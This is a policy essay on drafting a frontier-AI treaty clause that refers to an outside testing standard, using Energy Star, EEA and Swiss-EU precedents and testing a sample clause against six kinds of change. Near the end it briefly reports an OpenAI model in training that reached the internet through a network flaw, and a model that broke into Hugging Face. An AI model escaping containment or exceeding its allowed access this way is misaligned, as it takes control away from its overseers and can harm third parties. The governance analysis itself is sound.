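If the two had not agreed by the end of the second meeting, the proposer withdrew its proposal and the agreement no longer covered the product. A dispute over laptops would have ended the shared label for laptops. This rule kept an outdated specification from staying in use under a logo that buyers trusted. It would be a bad rule for dangerous AI models, because a government could get rid of a test by proposing a change to it and then refusing to compromise. In an AI treaty, the old test should stay in force until the parties agree on a new one.

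The procedure worked in practice. INFORSE-Europe's *Energy Star* lists updates in 2014 and 2015. The 2014 update added servers and backup power supplies and revised the specifications for displays and imaging equipment, and the 2015 update was for computers. The Commission estimated in 2012 that the programme had cut the electricity use of office equipment sold over the previous three years by about 16%.

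The partners instead disagreed about who should check that products meet the specifications. Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic had certified their own products. In 2010 American investigators obtained the label for an imaginary petrol-powered alarm clock, and the United States moved to certification by independent bodies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) rejected this for Europe because it would put small manufacturers at a disadvantage. The new agreement therefore had two certification systems, and the two sides no longer automatically accepted each other's registrations. An AI treaty could have the same trouble if two countries used the same tests but only one trusted developers to run them on their own models.

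The agreement lasted five years and required the parties to discuss renewal at least a year before it ended. EU law also required the Commission to report on the programme, and on alternatives to it, at least two years before expiry. According to INFORSE-Europe, the Commission did not publish its evaluation plan until April 2016, less than two years before expiry. The agreement lapsed on 20 February 2018.

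The reasons are not well documented. The Commission had been considering alternatives since at least 2012. Trellis' *Scrapping Energy Star labels leaves a vacuum in Europe* guesses that the Commission was uneasy about American plans to cut the programme's funding and intended to extend the EU's own energy labels to office equipment. Three industry associations, in a statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2018), complained that nobody had consulted them or shown them an assessment that supported the decision.

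The EU could not carry on alone under the same label, because the EPA owned the name and logo and the agreement required the EU to stop using them. An EU rule required central governments to buy equipment at least as efficient as the shared specifications, but only "for the duration of the Agreement". The Commission advised public buyers to stop mentioning Energy Star in tenders. Trellis expected a new EU label for computers to take three or four years.

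If the EU had renewed its Energy Star agreement, it would soon have had to plan for the loss of the text and then deal with a new author, all within ten months. The EPA drafted plans in May 2025 to eliminate Energy Star, though Congress went on to fund it (*The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump. What about other efficiency efforts?*, The Independent). On 3 March 2026, the EPA and the Department of Energy agreed that the department would take the lead, according to BOMA (2026), an association of building owners. The two agencies had settled their transition plan by September (Freedman 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*).

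### Switzerland, the EEA and a neighbour's laws

Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have spent three decades adopting laws that the EU writes. They are not EU members, but they belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, in force since 1994. Switzerland takes part in some of the single market through separate treaties.

Under Articles 99 and 100 of the EEA Agreement, the European Commission consults experts from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein when it prepares a law, as it does experts from EU members, and involves them in preparing detailed rules. The three states have no vote when the EU's Parliament and Council decide on the law. The law applies to them only if a joint committee with the EU adds it to the agreement. They must take a single position in that committee, so a refusal by Norway also keeps the law out of Iceland and Liechtenstein.

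If the EEA states refuse a new EU law, Article 102 gives the two sides at least six months to look for a solution, such as accepting that the EEA states' own laws are equivalent. If they fail, the part of the agreement that the new law affects is provisionally suspended after a further six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired. In 2011 Norway's government announced that it would refuse a directive opening the letter post to competition. The EU did not suspend anything, and a new Norwegian government dropped the refusal in 2013. No dispute has yet ended in a suspension under Article 102, probably because suspension would harm both sides.

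Most of Switzerland's market treaties work more like static references, because a joint committee has to agree to each update. This protects Switzerland from new duties, but its exporters can face new barriers if the EU changes its rules and doesn't agree to update the treaty. On 26 May 2021, the Swiss government ended talks on a broader treaty with the EU. New EU rules on medical devices took effect the same day. The EU had declined to update its agreement with Switzerland on recognising each other's product checks, so the agreement still referred to the old rules. Swiss manufacturers now needed a representative inside the EU to sell there, even though Switzerland had not broken any promise.

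The Swiss treaty on Schengen, the area without routine border checks, sets a much harsher penalty for refusal. Switzerland takes part in preparing new Schengen laws, again without a vote, and has up to two years to accept one if its constitution requires that long. If it refuses, the treaty ends unless the joint committee finds another solution within 90 days. In May 2019 about 64% of Swiss voters accepted stricter EU gun rules, which they could have rejected only by putting the whole treaty at risk.

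Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package of agreements in December 2024. The package would replace the static approach in several areas, including air and land transport, product approval and the free movement of people. Switzerland would normally adopt new EU laws in those areas and gain a say in drafting them. Each adoption would still need a joint decision and, where Swiss law provides for it, a vote in parliament or a referendum. If Switzerland refused, the EU could take compensatory measures, and an arbitral tribunal could decide whether they were proportionate.

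Under the Swiss government's timetable, parliament would examine the package in 2026 and a popular vote would follow in 2027 at the earliest, so the older rules on updating the market treaties still apply in December 2026. Opponents object that Switzerland would have to accept EU law under threat of sanctions. Supporters answer that Switzerland already adapts to much EU law in practice, with less influence than under the package and no tribunal to limit the EU's response.

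For an AI treaty, the proposed Swiss rule on refusal is the best of these models. Ending a whole safety treaty over one edition would harm everyone, including the party that had a good reason to refuse. Suspending only the affected part is better, but if that part is a duty to test, suspension would reward a government that wanted to avoid testing. When a country refuses a new edition, the previous one should continue to bind it, and the other parties should be able to withdraw a proportionate benefit, such as recognition of its test results.

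### Advance notice and a seat at the table

The Testing Institute would not be a party to the treaty, so the treaty could not order it to warn anyone. It can make notice a condition instead:

> A new edition has no effect under this Agreement until 90 days after the Secretariat receives it with a list of all changes.

A 90-day delay before changes take effect prevents surprises like the one Anthropic's February rewrite would have caused. Every change still takes effect after the 90 days, however bad it is, so the delay is useful mainly because it gives the parties time to use their other protections. It also holds up urgent corrections, so the treaty should allow developers to run a corrected test early as long as they keep running the old one.

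Governments can stop some bad changes before publication if they have a role in the author's procedure. The secretariat could sign a contract with the Testing Institute that gives the parties drafts, a right to speak and perhaps votes. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. In Codex the EU could be outvoted, under Energy Star it had a veto, and in the EEA Norway's experts can only advise. A right to speak without a vote still helps with mistakes, since an author may be glad to learn that some country's law makes a test impossible to run, but it does little to stop bad changes that the author makes deliberately.

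A government could use a veto to keep an obsolete test, and a company is unlikely to give foreign governments a vote on its safety framework. The parties will therefore have to rely on protections inside the treaty for company texts.

### Non-regression, and a minimum in the treaty itself

A non-regression clause lets later editions raise the level of protection but not lower it. It stops the Testing Institute from simply deleting the chemical weapons test. The clause still allows stricter and wider editions, so it protects the public but doesn't help a developer facing an unreasonable new demand.

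Clauses that guard against weaker standards already exist. Under the proposed Swiss–EU package, Switzerland would not have to adopt later EU rules that weakened pay protection for workers whom foreign firms send there on short jobs. In their 2020 trade agreement, the EU and Britain promised not to reduce their labour and environmental protection below the level at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. The agreement defines that level as the protection their laws provide "overall", so either side can weaken one rule if it makes up for it elsewhere.

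The word "overall" is hard to apply when an edition trades one protection for another. The second edition of the Model Testing Standard, for example, replaces the chemical weapons test with one for self-copying. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old test catches 80% of the models that could help someone make a chemical weapon, and the new one catches 50% of those that could copy themselves. A government that considers the two dangers equally serious, given the likelihood and harm of each, would count 80 points of protection lost and 50 gained. If it considered self-copying twice as serious, it would count the gain as 100 and the edition as an improvement.

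Whether the edition breaks the clause depends on whether self-copying is more or less than 1.6 times as serious as chemical weapons. Nobody can estimate that ratio with much confidence, so two honest governments could disagree, and a tribunal would have no better way of deciding.

Drafters can avoid the comparison by applying the clause to each danger separately:

> An edition has no effect under this Agreement to the extent that it lowers protection against any danger listed in Annex A.

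Developers would then have to run both tests. The added cost is easier to measure than the risk of dropping a test.

Some trade-offs involve only one danger, so separating the dangers does not settle them. For example, the institute might replace a public chemical weapons test with a secret one because developers had begun training their models on the published questions. The results would become more reliable, but outside researchers could no longer check them. An edition might also replace one thorough test before release with lighter monitoring for as long as the model is in use. The treaty needs a technical panel to decide such cases and publish its reasons, and the old method should remain compulsory until the panel decides. The conference should be able to overrule the panel by a large majority, because otherwise one cautious panel could keep a useless test in force for years.

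Writing a minimum into the treaty avoids most of these arguments. The treaty could require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks, and whether it can copy itself, "whatever the Model Testing Standard provides". The institute could then change how developers run the tests but could not remove a danger from the list. Any change that meets the minimum would still take effect, even one that made the tests too weak to show much, so the treaty should also state what counts as a failure.

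The minimum will become outdated, because only the parties can change it. The Energy Star agreement dealt with this by aiming for specifications that no more than the best 25% of product models on the market could meet, so the target rose automatically as products improved. A similar rule for AI would be risky, since the safest quarter of frontier models might still be unsafe. A fixed minimum with a scheduled review is better.

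### When the author abandons the text

If the Testing Institute closes or withdraws its standard, the treaty can return to the last approved edition:

> If the author withdraws the Standard or ceases to maintain it, the last edition that the Conference has approved continues to apply.

Returning to the last approved edition keeps a duty in force even if the standard's author no longer maintains it. If a split produces rival editions, the parties keep using the last common edition until the conference chooses between the rivals. But the text can go out of date, and this approach works only if the parties may still use that edition. The EU, for example, could not keep the Energy Star logo. The secretariat should therefore hold a complete copy of every approved edition, including any confidential test questions, and a licence to publish and adapt it that survives the author's withdrawal.

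Under a purely dynamic reference, the parties have no approved edition to return to. Drafters can solve this by having the conference approve the first edition when the treaty enters into force, even if later editions apply automatically.

Naming a substitute standard in the treaty helps when the old text is too outdated to keep. The treaty could say that a particular edition of another standard applies if the institute publishes nothing for two years. This prevents a gap like the one that followed Energy Star's end in Europe. However, the substitute may cover different dangers, and its author can also change or withdraw it. The parties should name a dated edition and check every few years that it would still work. If no suitable substitute exists, which is likely for frontier testing now, naming a poor one could do more harm than temporarily returning to the old edition.

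The last of these clauses makes the reference expire unless the parties renew it. The parties must then regularly consider whether the author still deserves their trust, which they might otherwise avoid. The clause also stops a neglected or captured standard from binding them indefinitely. But any party that can block renewal can end the duty by doing nothing, and even parties that value the duty may miss the date. Energy Star lapsed although its users wanted to keep it.

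For a safety duty, only the author's right to issue new editions that take effect automatically should expire. After five years, for example, the current edition would become fixed unless the conference renewed that right. If the parties could not agree, they would still have an ageing test rather than none.

### Suspension and withdrawal

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers little help to a party that wants to leave because of a change. Article 60 allows parties to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, meaning a serious violation by another party. The Testing Institute is not a party, and governments that follow its new edition under a dynamic reference are doing what they promised. The argument for a breach is stronger if the author is part of a government, as the EPA is, and that government rewrote the text to escape its own duties. Even then, the other parties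 would have to prove that the change broke the treaty.

Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must affect an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Parties that wrote "as amended from time to time" would struggle to claim that they had not foreseen an amendment. In the 1997 case about the Danube dams, Hungary pointed to the fall of communism, the project's shrinking economic value and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument and said that such arguments could succeed only in exceptional cases.

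Article 61 applies if something indispensable to carrying out the treaty disappears for good. A withdrawn standard would seldom qualify, since regulators could keep using an old copy. A party would have a stronger claim if the treaty required a certificate that only the Testing Institute could issue. A party relying on any of these articles must normally notify the others and give them three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

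If the treaty has no clause on withdrawal, Article 56 presumes that a party may not leave. It makes exceptions where the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must then give at least 12 months' notice. Drafters should write their own rules, beginning with a remedy smaller than withdrawal:

> A Party may suspend the application of a new edition to itself for up to 180 days by giving the Secretariat its reasons. The previous edition applies to that Party in the meantime.

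The clause lets a government stop a harmful edition from taking effect in its country before the conference can meet. A government could also use it to delay a good edition, so the suspension should end after 180 days unless the conference extends it. During the suspension, the parties would have different duties, as they do under an opt-out.

A right to withdraw is still necessary, because few parliaments would accept a changing text without one. The Energy Star agreement required three months' notice, which was enough for labels on printers. A developer could do far more with three months' warning that its government was about to stop requiring safety tests, so a year is more suitable. The treaty should also require the conference to meet within that year to consider the edition that caused the dispute. If a government leaves because a standard has become too weak, the conference loses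 a vote for a stronger one, so it should have a chance to repair the text first.

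## A sample clause for a frontier AI agreement, tested on six changes

If a treaty's normal update procedure accepts good editions of a standard and rejects bad ones, the parties have less reason to suspend or leave the treaty. The clause below is an invented example of such a procedure. It assumes an agreement among 30 states that refers to a fictional Model Testing Standard.

> Article 7 (illustration)
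>
> 1. Each Party shall ensure that developers in its territory test every frontier model before release. The tests shall follow the edition of the Model Testing Standard that is in Annex A on the day of release.
>
> 2. The Secretariat shall send the Parties each new edition of the Standard, or any text that replaces the Standard, within 7 days of its publication.
>
> 3. Within 21 days of that notice, the Technical Panel shall report whether the new edition is stricter or looser than the one in Annex A. An edition is stricter only if the Panel finds that it does not lower protection against any danger listed in Annex B.
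>
> 4. A stricter edition replaces the one in Annex A 45 days after the report, unless 10 Parties have objected by then.
>
> 5. A looser edition, or a stricter one to which 10 Parties have objected, replaces the one in Annex A only if 20 Parties vote for it.
>
> 6. If the Panel reports that a stricter edition is urgent, that edition applies provisionally from the day of the report for up to 120 days.

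Paragraph 1 lets each parliament read a complete edition before ratification, and the words "on the day of release" settle which edition counts if an update arrives while a developer is testing. Paragraph 2 makes the secretariat, not the Testing Institute, responsible for the notice. Paragraph 3 leaves the comparison to specialists and treats an edition as looser when the comparison is in doubt. Paragraph 4 lets improvements take effect even when governments are slow to reply. Paragraph 5 requires governments to actively approve a looser edition. Paragraph 6 allows a quick but temporary response to an emergency.

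Under paragraphs 4 and 5, not replying to a stricter edition has the effect of accepting it, while not replying to a looser one has the effect of opposing it. Suppose nine governments oppose a new edition, nine support it and 12 do not reply. A stricter edition would take effect, because blocking it requires 10 objections. A looser edition would fail, because it needs 20 votes and has only nine.

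### How long an update takes

A routine update takes at most 73 days from publication: 7 for the notice, 21 for the panel and 45 for objections. An urgent edition takes effect within 28 days and can remain provisional until day 148. It becomes permanent on day 73 unless ten or more governments object, in which case the others have the remaining 75 days to gather 20 votes for it.

The new tests become binding between governments on those dates, so each party would need a regulator that can adopt new editions by then.

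The big developers released new models about as often in 2026. Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Their successors came 84 days later, on 1 September, the date on its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The next pair followed 69 days after that, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI released models at a similar pace. Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* reports that the release began on 3 September, and Tom's Hardware's *GPT 6 Astra* puts that a little under two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, so GPT-6.2 Astra came at least 67 days after GPT-6 Astra.

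A routine update would therefore take about as long as one developer takes to produce its next frontier model. But the two companies together released at least six leading models between 9 June and 9 November, more than one a month. One was Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September and matched or beat Fable 5.1 on many evaluations, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

If the Testing Institute had published a stricter edition on 1 September, and everyone had used all the time allowed, the new edition would have bound the parties on 13 November. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would all have been released under the old edition, Fable 5.2 four days before the new one took effect. That delay seems tolerable for an ordinary improvement, because later models would have to meet the new edition.

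The urgent procedure has less room for delay. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and it began releasing the model 27 days later. If the institute had published an urgent cybersecurity test on 7 August, the test might not have applied until 4 September, one day after the release began.

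The time limits for urgent editions should therefore be shorter. Sending a document takes a day at most. The panel should need less time than the 25 days OpenAI took to go from that first suspicion to a firm finding that Astra met its Critical threshold, because OpenAI was testing a model and the panel only has to compare two texts. With one day for the notice and seven for the panel, the new test would have applied by 15 August.

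Frequent revisions would also make the 73-day periods overlap. Anthropic issued five editions of its safety policy in 2026, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If the Testing Institute published at those intervals, each new edition would arrive before the previous one's 73 days had ended, and governments would sometimes be considering three at once. Restarting the 73 days with each edition would be worse, because on Anthropic's dates no new edition would have become binding until 19 September, 207 days after the first of the five.

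The overlap also creates a loophole. Suppose one edition adds a test for self-copying and the next, five weeks later, removes it. The panel has to report on the second edition by day 63, when the first is not yet in Annex A. Compared with the annexed text, the second edition lowers no requirement, so it counts as stricter. The self-copying test becomes binding on day 73, and about five weeks later it is removed without a vote. Paragraph 3 should therefore require the panel to compare each new edition with the annexed one and with any stricter edition that is waiting to take effect.

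### The six changes

The table shows the results of six possible changes under three kinds of reference. The sample clause is the version printed above, without the repairs.

| What the author does | Static reference | Dynamic reference | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the capability level that triggers safeguards | The old level stays | The higher level applies at once, and some models escape the safeguards | The old level stays unless 20 states vote for the higher one |
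| Adds a costly new test | Developers need not run it | Developers must run it at once | Developers must run it by day 73, unless 10 states object and 20 do not vote for it |
| Merges the text into a new document | The old edition applies | Uncertain, unless the reference covers successors | The old edition applies while the panel compares the texts |
| Goes bankrupt or withdraws the text | The old edition applies and goes out of date | Uncertain; probably the last edition | The old edition applies and goes out of date |
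| Issues an urgent fix after an incident | The fix does not apply | The fix applies at once | The fix applies provisionally by day 28 |
| Publishes an edition stricter on biology and looser on autonomy | Neither change applies | Both changes apply at once | Neither change applies unless 20 states accept both |

The dynamic reference is the fastest way to adopt the author's good changes, but it doesn't protect the parties from bad ones. The blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. With a dynamic reference to such a policy, 30 governments would also have to trust its author.

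The sample clause handles the first change well if the panel can recognise it, and a higher number is easy to spot. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Raising it to 10²⁵ would permit models like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Thresholds written in words are harder to compare. One of the tests in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic explains that if effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean 81-fold growth. It was unclear whether the threshold is crossed when overall progress is steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic said it is not. A panel could fairly call this a loosening, since it rules out one way of reaching the threshold,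 or accept that Anthropic had only clarified what it had always meant.

Four months later Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock market filing of 10 November, which bases the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But if Anthropic finds its own threshold this hard to apply, outside specialists will often be unable to predict in 21 days whether new wording will trigger safeguards earlier or later. Paragraph 3 therefore treats doubtful editions as looser. The drawback is that some harmless clarifications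 will need 20 votes.

The second change would mainly burden developers. OpenAI's new monitoring gives some idea of how heavy that burden can be under a strict requirement. OpenAI is paying for extra computation and expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the institute required something similar of every developer, the few governments with large developers would have to find enough allies to reach ten objections. The other governments would get the protection with almost none of the burden, so a burdensome test that was not very useful could pass. The panel's report should estimate the burden and say what the test would detect that existing ones miss, although governments could still ignore the report.

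Mergers are plausible because developers already spread their safety rules over several documents. The system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both cite a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a developer merged two such documents, the words "any text that replaces the Standard" would at least start the procedure. The panel might then have to find the testing rules in a much longer document that also covers incident reports and staff complaints. The panel should be able to put only the relevant part in Annex A, since governments could otherwise accept duties on subjects the treaty was never meant to cover.

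After a bankruptcy the clause works no better than a static reference. The annexed text still binds everyone, but every update begins with a publication by the author, and there is no longer an author to publish anything. At the 2026 pace, a single developer would release four or five frontier models in the first year without updates. One more sentence would solve most of this:

> If no new edition appears for 12 months, the Panel or any 5 Parties may propose one, and paragraphs 3 to 6 apply to it.

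Faster deadlines would not be enough for an urgent fix, because the duty in paragraph 1 is to test models before release, and a rule on containing models during training would not fit it. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was still in training, used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet. To cover such incidents, negotiators would have to extend the duty to the start of training.

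Even then, the treaty would be too slow to deal with the incident itself. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September and resumed well before a panel's 21-day deadline would have passed. The developer, or a regulator with the power to order a halt, has to respond first. An urgent edition is useful afterwards, when developers that have not had the incident need to make the same correction.

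### Where the clause does worst

The sample clause does worst on the sixth change. An edition that improves the biology tests but weakens the autonomy tests counts as looser, so it needs 20 votes. Eleven governments can block the better biology tests by not replying, even if all 30 want them. In the other cases the clause delays a good change or leaves an old text in place, but here it can block an improvement indefinitely because the same edition also weakens the autonomy tests.

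It also lets the author pressure governments. An institute that wanted to drop an expensive autonomy test could publish the deletion together with a new biology test that few governments would dare to reject. Many might vote for the package, and the higher voting requirement would then fail to stop the deletion.

Mixed editions are a real possibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The first was the July change that a panel might have called looser. The second came in May, and Anthropic said it was meant to match the threat more closely. A panel that met only twice a year would have had to judge both together. OpenAI's April 2025 edition dropped persuasion, but OpenAI presented it as setting stronger requirements for safeguards.

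The best repair is to let the panel divide an edition:

> Where parts of an edition can operate separately, the Panel shall report on each part, and paragraphs 4 to 6 apply to each part as if it were an edition.

The stricter biology tests would then become binding by day 73, but the weaker autonomy tests would need 20 votes to take effect. Until the weaker tests were approved, developers would run the new biology tests and the old autonomy tests.

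Dividing an edition works only if its parts are separate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old edition requires 100 hours of expert testing for biology and 100 for autonomy, and that the institute's new edition keeps the total at 200 but requires 150 and 50. If the panel divides the new edition, developers must spend 150 hours on biology and 100 on autonomy, a quarter more than either edition requires. There may not be enough qualified testers for that. The panel should say so in its report, and governments can then decide whether to accept the new split or pay for the extra hours.

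Dividing editions also gives the panel more power, since its findings determine whether a government's silence counts as accepting or rejecting a change. If the panel wrongly calls a looser part stricter, ten governments have to notice and object within 45 days to block it. A small group of specialists could make that mistake honestly, or under pressure from a government or a developer. It would be safer to let any five parties demand a second opinion from outside specialists, and to treat the part as looser until that opinion arrives.

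### A checklist for someone else's clause

Readers can ask these questions about other clauses. Most take only a few minutes to answer with the clause and the referenced text side by side.

1. Which document and which edition does the clause name, and is the text attached? If the clause gives only a title or a web address, find out who can change what is there.

2. Does the referenced text depend on other texts? Anthropic's policy relies on a separate roadmap of safety goals, and the company moves a goal to an archive once it has completed or substantially changed it. It took a goal on finding weaknesses in its safeguards off the roadmap on 19 October 2026, after completing it, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A reference to a dated edition of the policy would not have kept that goal on the roadmap.

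3. What else is the text used for? GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. An author may rewrite its text to satisfy one of those laws and change the treaty as a side effect.

4. When does the clock start? Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons. A dynamic reference could bind governments for a month to wording they had not seen. The sample clause would start on publication, so up to 103 days could pass between the change and its effect on the treaty.

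5. Who decides whether a change is stricter or looser, and what happens if they cannot tell or miss the deadline?

6. What does silence mean? Work out the smallest number of governments that can block a stricter edition, and then do the same for a looser one. If it is easier to weaken the standard than to strengthen it, the clause needs rewriting.

7. How many days pass from publication to binding effect? Compare the total with the gap between recent frontier releases, and add the time that the slowest important country needs to change its own rules.

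8. Which edition applies to a model that a developer is training, testing or already selling when the update arrives?

9. Can an urgent rule take effect before the next major release? Check when it lapses, and whether someone could keep renewing it to avoid a vote.

10. Can governments accept part of an edition? If they can, someone must have the authority to publish the combined text.

11. What applies if the author disappears or the governments cannot agree? The answer should be an actual text that regulators can keep using, and somebody should have the power to replace it.

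12. What would the clause produce for each of the six changes in the table? Two people should write down their answers separately. Where they disagree, the parties probably will too, and it is much cheaper to fix the wording before signature.
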